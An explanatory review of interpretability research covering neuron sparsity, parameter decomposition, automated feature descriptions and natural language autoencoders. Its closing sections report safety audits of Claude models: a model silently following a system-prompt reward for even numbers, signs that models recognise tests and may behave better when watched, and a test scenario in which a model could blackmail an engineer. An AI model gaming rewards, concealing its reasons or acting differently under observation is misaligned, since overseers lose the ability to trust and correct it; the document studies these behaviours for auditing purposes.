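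*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from November, gives firmer evidence. It covers Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single computational role or one role that mattered far more than the others, although some were genuinely polysemantic. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare second role for tornadoes.

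Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. A judge model that saw only the description could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since "American places" would probably separate passages about Colorado from random text nearly as well as "Colorado" would. Simulation, which means predicting the neuron's activation on each token from its description, is a harder test. Replacing an ablated neuron's activations with simulated ones repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired, but only in the range where the neuron is strongly active.

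Work at Anthropic supports the same conclusion. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to the output. An MLP neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, and the Jacobian lens can translate that vector into words. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The prompts have little in common, but the neuron adds "John" in both. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

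In the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions, so this doesn't show that each neuron represents only one. The study also found that changing a model's answer to a factual question usually requires changing many neurons, though these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A person can therefore understand each neuron's contribution but has to combine many of them to explain one answer.

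*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that neurons usually detect harmful text better than keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons need no training or labels, which may partly offset their disadvantage against trained classifiers.

### What the critics dispute

Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier, according to Newsroom America's report. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove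 AI* (2026) also reports Nanda's complaint that the essay stretches the word "readable" too far.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are compatible because they measure different things. A researcher can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how thousands of them together produce an answer. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken the claims too far and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

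*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), the most detailed reply so far, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token when the allowed rise in loss is fixed at 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, with the share falling from 37.9% to 21.5% across the Gemma 3 family. But the number they needed rose, because they have so many more neurons.

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
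|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The model that Tigges and colleagues chose also looks a little less sparse when one more expert is counted. They left that expert, which is active on every token, untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons kept under the same rule rose from about 8% to about 18%, or to 12% when all the neurons were ranked together.

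In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which chooses the tokens each expert receives. A neuron that receives only one type of token will look specialised regardless of what it computes. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. Tigges and colleagues studied a model whose router depends much less on the token, so the finding may not apply to that model.

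The title of this reply overstates its results. They measure sparsity, and a model could need 286,000 neurons per token even if every one of them were easy to describe. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% figure. The results still show that explaining everything a large model does on one token would take a very long list, even if each entry were easy to understand.

Another reply is that a description that works on the ordinary text researchers use may fail in unfamiliar situations. For example, a neuron that grows offshoots could have one that no ordinary passage activates. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that one original purpose of interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

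### Why connections are hard to read

Weights don't change with the input, so a researcher who understood them might learn what a model would do on untested text. Understanding the weights takes more than knowing what each neuron or latent represents, because overlapping directions make the connections between neurons or latents hard to interpret.

Suppose one latent writes to the residual stream along a unit vector $w$, and a later latent reads from it along a unit vector $r$. Ignoring the layers in between, the weight of the connection is $r \cdot w$, which measures how much the two directions overlap. When there are more latents than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, so many unrelated pairs get a nonzero weight by accident. A nonzero weight is therefore not enough to show that a connection is real.

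In a space of 2,500 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.02. If a latent reads from 16,000 earlier latents with random directions, about 200 of its weights would exceed 0.05 in magnitude by chance, and a useful connection of 0.05 would be hard to distinguish from them.

These accidental weights can be harmless because few latents are active at once, and the combinations that would wrongly activate the later latent may never occur in real text. The weights alone don't show which combinations occur. A circuit diagram for a single prompt mostly avoids this problem by including only the latents active on that prompt, but it applies only to that prompt.

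Even if every neuron represented only one concept, some neurons' output directions would still overlap. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues that polysemantic neurons and overlapping directions are separate problems. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, all writing into a residual stream with a few thousand dimensions, so their output directions can't all be at right angles to each other.

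### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for the parts of the weights that the model uses on each input. The latest version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, which the paper calls subcomponents:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta.$$

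Each piece measures how far the incoming activation extends along $v_c$ and writes that amount along $u_c$. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The term $\Delta$ is the remainder, so the pieces and $\Delta$ always sum to the original weights.

A small example shows what the method is looking for:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

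For the input $(0.6,\ 0.8)$, the second piece contributes $0.8 \times 0.6 - 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0$, so removing it changes nothing, even though all four numbers in the matrix affect the output. Splitting the same matrix into its two columns would also add up correctly, but this input would need both columns. The input $(1,\ 0)$ needs only one column, but it needs both pieces of the split above. The best split therefore depends on which inputs the model receives, and a researcher can't find it from the weights alone.

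Training finds the pieces in four steps, which it repeats many times:

1. A second network, the causal importance network, predicts which pieces the model needs on a given prompt. Training pushes it to choose as few as possible.
2. The method removes or weakens the other pieces and compares the output with the original model's.
3. It searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage.
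4. It adjusts the pieces and the predictions so that the output survives even that combination.

The search matters because errors can cancel. Suppose the network marks 100 pieces as unneeded, but 50 of them each raise the correct answer's score by 0.01 and the other 50 each lower it by 0.01. Removing all 100 leaves the score unchanged, and removing a random half typically shifts it by only about 0.05. Removing just the 50 that raise the score lowers it by 0.5. The previous version of the method, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), tried random removals, so it could easily miss a case like this.

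The original version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, was harder to scale because each of its components spans the whole model and takes as much memory as the model itself. For a model with 67 million parameters, 10,000 components would require 670 billion numbers, whereas a component that is a piece of a single matrix needs only two vectors.

### What the pieces look like

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model of that size. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* reports about 10,000 pieces across the model's 24 weight matrices, many of them active in recognisable contexts. Compared with transcoders, VPD achieved a better balance between sparsity and accuracy and split features less, and its pieces were about as interpretable. VPD therefore improves how the parts relate to the model's own computation, but it doesn't make them easier to name.

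The clearest advance concerns attention, which many circuit diagrams hold fixed rather than explain. An attention layer has several heads, each moving information between tokens in its own way, and VPD can find pieces that span more than one head. In one layer, two of these pieces together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". However, the verb piece also works with another piece in a mostly overlapping role, so even here the pieces don't each correspond to a separate mechanism.

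The researchers also traced why the model predicts "her" after "the princess lost". One path carries a signal for femaleness forward from "princess", and another detects "lost" and raises the scores of pronouns including "her". The strengths in the diagram of these paths are rough approximations, and Bushnaq and colleagues caution that explaining such a diagram isn't the same as explaining the computation.

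The researchers tested one piece more directly by editing it. This piece recognises the eyes of emoticons such as ";)". When they changed its output to the direction for "o", the model completed emoticons as shocked faces. Ordinary retraining had similar side effects and performed somewhat better. The result is good evidence that the piece does what its description suggests, but one successful edit can't establish the same for 10,000 pieces.

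The decomposition isn't guaranteed to withstand damaging removals either, because there are far too many possible combinations to check and the search may miss the most damaging one. In a post that shares the paper's title, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team call parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready" for models people care about, but the model they decomposed has about one five-hundredth as many parameters as the one Tigges and colleagues used to study neurons.

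### The interpreting that remains

Studying neurons saves some work because researchers don't have to establish that a neuron exists in the model, as they do with a latent. The full set of neurons also reproduces an MLP's output exactly, with no leftover vector. But a short explanation has to leave out the weak activations. These become a new leftover part, and there is much less evidence that they can be described than there is for strong activations. There are also more neurons to describe than latents. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 expert neurons per layer on each token, compared with about 60 active latents in the Gemma dictionary discussed earlier.

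Parameter decomposition changes what researchers have to interpret more than it changes how much they have to interpret. Each piece of the weights consists of two directions, one that it reads and one that it writes, and neither comes with a meaning. Researchers find out what a piece does by looking at text where the model depends on it, much as they do for latents. They then have to work out how the pieces interact.

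Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, doesn't expect either approach to replace the rest. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he describes MLPs as already fairly sparse and tractable and sees parameter decomposition as the tool for attention. He still expects researchers to need a method that extracts features from activations in the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own.

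## How does a feature get its description, and how often is it wrong?

In most current work on latents and neurons, a language model writes the descriptions. Nobody has a dependable error rate for these descriptions. In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three experts diagnosed one dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, and their estimates of the share of well-explained latents ranged from 45% to 51%.

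Without automation, most latents would have no description, because there are too many for people to describe by hand. According to Kim and colleagues, a dictionary usually has 16,384 to 262,144 latents, and their experts needed nearly a minute per latent just to judge existing descriptions. At a minute each, the 16 million latents that Gao and colleagues trained for GPT-4 would take one person more than 130 years of full-time work. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) estimate that a language model can describe a million latents for about $200.

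### The procedure

Paulo and colleagues' version, which many later studies use or adapt, has five steps:

1. Run the model on 10 million tokens of web text and record where each latent is active.
2. For each latent, pick 40 passages of 32 tokens that activate it, and mark the active tokens and their strengths.
3. Give the passages to a language model, the explainer, which writes a short description of what they have in common.
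4. Give only the description to a scorer, usually also a language model, which predicts the latent's activity on other passages.
5. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

In a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 131,000 latents, 15% were never active on those 10 million tokens, so the explainer had no examples from which to describe them.

The description depends heavily on which passages the explainer is shown. If it is shown only the passages that activate the latent most, it tends to write a specific description that doesn't cover the weaker activations. Using passages from every level of strength can make the description too broad to mean much. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based on randomly sampled passages cover more of a latent's behaviour but sometimes fit the strongest examples less well.

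There are several ways to do the scoring:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Simulation | How well the scorer predicts the latent's activation on every token |
| Detection | How well it tells passages that activate the latent from passages that don't |
| Fuzzing | How well it tells correctly marked tokens from wrongly marked ones |
| Intervention | How much likelier the description seems after the scorer reads text that the model wrote with the latent amplified |

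Simulation is the oldest. If $a_t$ is the real activation on token $t$ and $\hat{a}_t$ the prediction, the score is their correlation:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}.$$

Paulo and colleagues prefer yes-or-no questions about whether a latent is active. A typical latent is active in fewer than one passage in 10,000, so knowing whether it is active tells you more than knowing how strongly.

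### A description that fits the best examples

The latent and activations in this table are invented. The latent responds to the word "court", but most strongly in sentences about tennis. An explainer given only the passages that activated it most strongly has described it as "tennis matches".

| Passage (invented) | Activation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| She walked onto Centre Court | 9 | active | hit |
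| The clay court suited his backhand | 9 | active | hit |
| Rain left the grass court unplayable | 8 | active | hit |
| The court dismissed the appeal | 3 | inactive | miss |
| The king held court at Versailles | 3 | inactive | miss |
| They met in the court behind the chapel | 2 | inactive | miss |
| Her second serve hit the net | 0 | active | false alarm |
| He broke his racket in the final set | 0 | active | false alarm |
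| The soup needs more salt | 0 | inactive | correct |
| The train was late again | 0 | inactive | correct |

A common test mixes top passages with random ones, like the first three and last two rows here. Predictions based on the description are correct for all five, and their correlation with the activations is above 0.99. Across all ten rows, the predictions are correct for half of the active passages and half of the inactive ones, which is no better than chance. The correlation is still 0.49 because three large activations dominate it.

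The common test hides both kinds of error. It leaves out weak activations, so misses don't show up, and random text seldom mentions tennis, so false alarms don't show up either. Finding these errors requires examples with weaker activations and what *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) calls "hard negatives", passages that fit the description but may not activate the latent.

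### Patterns in random directions

This problem predates the use of sparse autoencoders on language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the final layer of BERT, an early Google language model. They ran it on 624,712 sentences from four collections and picked the ten with the highest values along a given direction. Two annotators then looked for a pattern in each set of ten, without knowing whether the sentences were the top ten or a random ten.

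| How the ten sentences were selected | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest on a real coordinate (a neuron) | 25 | 80% |
| Highest along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

The annotators found fewer patterns in the random sentences, so they weren't simply imagining the patterns. But a pattern along a direction doesn't show that the model uses that direction to represent it. BERT places similar sentences near one another, so the sentences furthest out along almost any direction tend to be alike.

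Comparing different collections of text exposed the illusion. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels had characters handling documents, business cards and a walkie-talkie. Across the four collections, the neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. An annotator who saw only one collection would have had no reason to doubt the description it suggested.

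BERT's coordinates are not sparse latents, so these percentages don't apply to modern dictionaries. The basic worry remains, because Korznikov and colleagues found that dictionaries with largely random directions also get good interpretation scores.

### Coffee and coffins

Recent failures are often easy to understand once someone tries the right text. Ronge and colleagues tested a latent in layer 29 of Llama 3.1 8B with the description "references to coffee". It was active on both "coffee shop" and "coffin" because it responds to the token "coff". When they suppressed it and had the model continue a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". The latent therefore behaved consistently, but its description was wrong. Ronge and colleagues see such latents as a problem for the whole approach, which is meant to find concepts rather than strings of letters.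 But "the letters coff" would have been an accurate description that people could use.

Other descriptions were wrong in different ways. A latent described as "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" was also active on exposure in photography. Another, described as mentions of climate change, was active on 96.67% of all tokens. Some descriptions fit well, including one for expressions of regret and sadness and one for phrases like "would have". Ronge and colleagues picked their cases by hand, so the study shows what kinds of error occur but not how common they are.

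*SAEExplainer* (2026) tests descriptions more systematically, by having a language model write new text from the description and checking whether that text activates the latent. Neuronpedia, a public website of dictionaries and their descriptions, labelled one latent as web development instructions, but text written to fit that label didn't activate it at all. The latent turned out to concern the programming language Dart. Another latent, labelled "third-person singular verbs", responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

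Latents can also fail to activate on text that closely resembles their own activating examples. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) generated passages that human judges couldn't distinguish from a latent's activating examples. Many latents that seemed interpretable often failed to activate on the new passages, and average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew wider. Absorption would produce such failures, but the result doesn't establish the cause.

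### One description, many latents

Even an accurate description may fit more than one latent. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) counted only 235 different labels across 722 latents that experts had labeled in Marks and colleagues' project on circuits. Of these latents, 82.1% shared a label with at least one other. Experts gave the label "plural nouns" to 101 latents, in 18 layers and four kinds of model component.

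McCann calculates that identifying one of 722 latents takes about 9.5 bits of information, and that a label provides 6.65 bits on average. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven latents that all fit the label. The annotators' notes often contained the distinctions that the labels left out, such as "algebra contexts" for one of the plural latents.

These figures probably overstate the problem for dictionaries in general. Marks and colleagues were studying how verbs agree with their subjects, so latents for plurals were bound to be common. It also makes sense for a model to represent plurals in several layers, and the same description may then be correct for each latent. This becomes a problem when a researcher says that a model uses "the plural noun latent", because there may be a hundred such latents with different effects.

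Machine-written descriptions can also suggest distinctions that aren't there. Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 latents with "coffee" in their descriptions across the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. For each of the five in layer 18, they wrote a list of ten words tailored to its description. Only two of the five lists activated their own latent more than the others.

The usual scores can't detect this. A detection score depends only on a description and on where one latent is active, so "plural nouns" can score well for every latent that responds to plurals. McCann proposes a score in which the judge sees two passages, one that activates only the latent in question and one that activates only a similar latent, and picks the one that fits the description better. A description that fits both latents equally would score about 0.5. McCann has not tested the proposal, which would need about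 32 times as many calls to the judge as one detection score.

### Is the explainer or the dictionary at fault?

A poor description can come from an explainer that missed a pattern or from a latent that has no pattern. Kim and colleagues built DECODE, an interface for telling these cases apart. For each of 16,384 latents, it shows passages that activate the latent at four levels of strength, descriptions by three language models, and three scores for each description. Experts first look for pairs of latents that divide one concept arbitrarily, then judge whether the descriptions fit, and finally decide what went wrong with those that don't.

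| Diagnosis | Source of the fault | Share of latents, by expert |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | none | 45–51% |
| No coherent pattern in the passages | dictionary | 43–46% |
| Explainers missed a pattern in spelling or form | explainer | 0.4–7% |
| Explainers missed the topic or context | explainer | 1.5–4.5% |
| Arbitrary split between two latents | dictionary | 0.1–0.3% |

An example of the last kind is a latent that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own latent. Each latent looked fine until an expert compared the two.

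If these shares are roughly right, better explainers would fix only a small part of the problem. But each expert gave a final diagnosis to only 85 to 106 latents by hand, and a classifier extended those judgements to the rest. To check the results, one of the researchers labelled 233 latents with help from a language model. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with these labels and every category counts equally, the experts' labels scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifier's only 0.23 to 0.29. The check was hard because DECODE deliberately sends ambiguous latents to the experts. Still, the even split between good and incoherent latents is a rough estimate, and the figures for the small categories are barely reliable.

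In the same check, labels based on interpretation score thresholds alone identified only 10% of the incoherent latents and marked 58% of them as well explained.

Some of the "incoherent" latents may have a clear function that isn't apparent from the inputs that activate them. Kim and colleagues mention this possibility, and Paulo and colleagues had already found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation. The passages that activate it have no simple theme, and its description scored only 0.6 on detection.

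### What activates a latent and what it does

A latent's encoder vector determines when it activates, and its decoder direction is what later layers use. The two can represent different concepts, since connecting the text a model has just processed with something else can help it predict the next word.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, give the example of a latent that is active on "cat" and "kitten" but, when amplified, makes words like "cute" and "lovely" more likely. Someone who knew it as the cat latent and amplified it to get more text about cats would get more of those words instead.

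DAFI is an AI agent that writes three descriptions for each latent: what activates it, what it promotes, and how the two are related. To test the input description, a language model writes passages that should activate the latent and near misses that shouldn't. At least 80% of the passages must activate it, and at least 80% of the near misses must not. The output description scores higher for covering tokens that the latent promotes and lower for covering tokens that it suppresses. If any part fails, the agent gathers more evidence and revises that part, for up to ten rounds.

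The agent found acceptable descriptions of both ends for 215 of 250 latents in Gemma 2 2B:

| Relation between input and output | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | Building materials; "mortar", "limestone" |
| Different but related concepts | 63.7% | Tourism; "Malibu", "Kauai" |
| No established connection | 7.0% | "Progress"; British forms such as "whilst" |

The boundary between the first two rows is a matter of judgement. Liu and colleagues count one latent as different but related because it responds to legal citations and promotes "Code", "amended" and "statutes", but many people would call these the same concept. Counting such cases as matches would lower the 70.7% figure for mismatches. The clear mismatches still matter for steering a model, because they show that a description of what a latent responds to doesn't reliably predict its effect on the output.

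DAFI is also expensive, using about 760,000 tokens per latent, which would come to more than 12 billion for a dictionary of 16,384 latents. It is affordable for a few latents of particular interest, but it doesn't replace the $200 method.

### Reading the output side and the weights

There are cheaper ways to describe what a latent does. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tried two of them. Vocabulary projection treats the latent's direction $v$ as if it were the model's final activation:

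$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v).$$

Here $\mathrm{LayerNorm}$ is the model's final rescaling step, and $W_U$ gives the token scores, as in the Jacobian lens. An explainer receives the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The other method amplifies the latent on 32 short prompts and records which tokens' scores change most.

To compare the descriptions, they had the model write text while they amplified the latent, then did the same with each of two random latents. A judge picked which of the three texts best matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the judge picked the right text 49% of the time using descriptions from activating passages and 56.5% of the time using those from vocabulary projection. Descriptions from activating passages were better at predicting inputs, and combining the methods generally improved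 results on both inputs and outputs.

Combining the input and output descriptions can reveal a meaning that neither shows alone. For example, one latent is active on text about business and competition and promotes words about war, which together suggest expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war". In a manual comparison of 100 latents, the two descriptions were similar for 41 and complementary for 23. For another 23, the output description expressed a more general version of the input concept, and for the remaining 13 the two had no clear relation.

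Output descriptions also helped with latents that had never been active on the available text and so seemed dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the descriptions to write new prompts, which activated 62% of these latents in the residual stream but only 9% in the MLPs. The main limitation of projection is that it describes everything in tokens, so it works poorly for a latent that represents position in a sentence.

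In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) interpret latents without text or an explainer. They multiply a latent's encoder vector by the model's token embeddings to see which tokens should activate it, and its decoder direction by $W_U$ to see which tokens it promotes. A latent passes if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling and in the model's representation, and if the scores concentrate on a few tokens. On the output side, an average of 24% of latents per layer passed in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B. These percentages depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer, so they don't directly measure how many latents are meaningful.

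Ablation supported the readings. Across 16 sets of tests, in 88–100% of pairs, removing a latent that had passed changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable latent did. In Llama 3.1 8B, the early latents mostly recognise input tokens and the late ones mostly promote output tokens, so a method that reads only inputs or only outputs would find little in half of the network. Latents that fail the test may still do something useful that a list of words is the wrong way to describe, such as changing which earlier tokens the next layer attends to.

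### What a score establishes

A high score means that a scorer could predict activity from the description on one set of passages. Another set may give a different result. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored latents from two models while varying the text collection, the random draw of passages, the explainer and the wording of the description. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7%. For every score except fuzzing, the ten best latents on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance.

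Average scores were much steadier, and rewording a description had little effect on simulation and detection scores. An average over many latents can therefore be informative about a dictionary if researchers keep everything else fixed, but one latent's score on one draw is poor evidence about that latent.

Test design can also reveal the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for latents in GPT-2. The software marked an average of 1.9 tokens in passages that activate a latent and 3.6 in passages that don't. A simple rule compared the number of marks in each passage with the known number in inactive passages. Averaged over both kinds of passage, it was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the descriptions.

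Those models weren't necessarily counting marks, since the one model tested scored about the same when Chen removed the cue. But the 83.8% figure alone isn't evidence that the descriptions are good. In a fairer test, on ordinary passages without the cues, predictions from the right description had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations, compared with 0.013 for predictions from another latent's description. The descriptions do contain information about when latents are active, but much less than the headline scores suggest.

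Most human checks test whether the automatic scorer is a fair substitute for a human reader. For *C²R* (2026), three annotators repeated GPT-5-mini's task on 30 latents and agreed with it on 97.3% of predictions, but the resulting scores correlated less closely, at 0.74. High agreement is easy to reach when most passages are inactive, and a person and a model given the same misleading examples can make the same mistake. Liu and colleagues had two researchers rate 40 of DAFI's descriptions of how input and output are related, and their ratings matched the automatic ones in 95.0% and 92.5% of cases.

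Agreement was much lower when specialists decided which latents were valid. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), a language model and a panel of three psychologists each reviewed 723 candidates. The language model kept 286 and the psychologists kept 138, with 103 in common. The psychologists therefore rejected nearly two-thirds of the latents the language model kept, and kept 35 that it rejected.

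## Can activations be translated directly into sentences?

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a short English text, then tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. It doesn't use a dictionary, so there are no latents to describe. Anthropic introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) and has since used it to audit several Claude models. The texts are fluent and have led to discoveries, but a false text can still help rebuild the activation, which is what training rewards.

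### Two translators trained together

The method uses three copies of a language model. The target stays fixed and supplies activations from a single layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through. The verbaliser receives a prompt asking it to explain a vector, with the activation inserted where a token's vector would normally go, and writes four or five snippets of text. The reconstructor reads only this text and returns a vector. If $h$ is the activation and $z$ is a text that the verbaliser $\mathrm{AV}$ writes about it, training reduces the average squared error of the reconstructor $\mathrm{AR}$:

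$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h).$$

Each round of training has four steps:

1. The verbaliser writes several texts about each activation in a batch.
2. The reconstructor turns each text into a vector, and a smaller error earns the text a higher reward.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write texts like the ones with the highest rewards.
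4. Ordinary regression adjusts the reconstructor so that its vectors come closer to the activations.

This process can't start with untrained copies, because an untrained verbaliser has never received an activation in place of a token and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 the text leading up to each activation and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. They trained both copies on its answers before starting reinforcement learning. A penalty then keeps the verbaliser close to this initial style, which helps keep the text readable. The style of the explanations, and perhaps some of their content, therefore comes from another model's guesses.

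After this warm start, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%, so 20–40% is still lost when the activations are translated into English. Public dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B leave a similar share unexplained, but the comparison is rough because the models differ and NLAs work on activations rescaled to length 1.

The main advantage over a list of latents is that one text has to account for the whole activation. With an SAE, the reader has to work out how dozens of separate labels fit together, whereas a sentence can state a relation, such as that the user writes in English but probably speaks Russian. An NLA also needs no separate labelling step, and it may pick up information that isn't stored along single directions. The drawbacks are that nobody can tell which part of the activation produced which sentence, and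 that the verbaliser, being a full language model, can add inferences of its own.

### Do the explanations become more informative?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on five tasks where they could anticipate what an activation should contain. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they studied, but sometimes only slightly. The NLA for Opus 4.6, for example, improved from 83% to 86% on a classification task. This NLA explained less variance than the other two but did best on four of the five tasks, so a better reconstruction score doesn't reliably mean a more informative text, at least across models. A language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the tasks measure progress in training but not whether the explanations add anything to the transcript.

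In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) designed tests closer to auditing, using the open model Qwen3-8B. They asked the model to judge a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. For almost all 32 wordings of these questions, Qwen was more accurate when it read explanations of four to eight activations than when it read the document. The activations therefore contain information that the model doesn't report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the document alone, so this advantage may not carry over to stronger models.

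Averaged over 12 training runs, every score rose sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became worse at revealing a book's period or the technique behind a maths answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that are more useful for reconstruction may replace details useful to an auditor.

### What the explanations found in Claude

In most of the case studies on Opus 4.6, the researchers used the explanations to form a hypothesis and then checked it in another way. For example, an early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned that language long before the model used it, and before any plausible cue in the prompt. This suggested that someone had translated prompts into English for the training data but left the answers in the original language. The researchers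 later found training data like this.

In another case, the model reported the correct answer to an arithmetic problem, 491, after a deliberately faulty tool had returned 492. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer instead of the tool's. A circuit diagram supported this account, showing that the model used both numbers but gave more weight to its own.

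The researchers also edited explanations to test whether they describe something the model uses. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet after "grab it", the explanation mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two resulting vectors. About half the time, the new line ended in "mouse" or "house". Replacing the activation with the vector from the edited explanation had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it worked in Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the rhyme planning.

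The effect of a second edit is harder to explain as a boost to particular words. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation produced a steering vector that made odd answers much more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured a belief behind the model's choice.

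Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, propose a weaker reading. The vector contains the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers earn a penalty. If so, the experiment shows that the state affects the choice, but not that it is a belief. The behaviour was also fragile, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

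### Does the model know it is being tested?

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves better than usual. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such recognition in explanations of the model's activations at 50 random tokens of each response. They flagged a transcript if any of its explanations referred to a test. They flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, although the model never voiced any suspicion. They also flagged 26% of transcripts from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

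Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers changed the conditions. Steering the model towards or away from awareness of testing moved the measure in the expected direction, and more realistic prompts lowered it or left it unchanged. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial prompts or a benchmark's format would respond the same way. The grader did count phrases such as "Consistent with swebench task format", which show that the model recognised a format but not necessarily that it thought someone was testing it.

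The percentages also don't reliably measure how often a model is suspicious. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the explanations showed awareness less often than the model's written reasoning did, apparently because the 50 random tokens mostly missed the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

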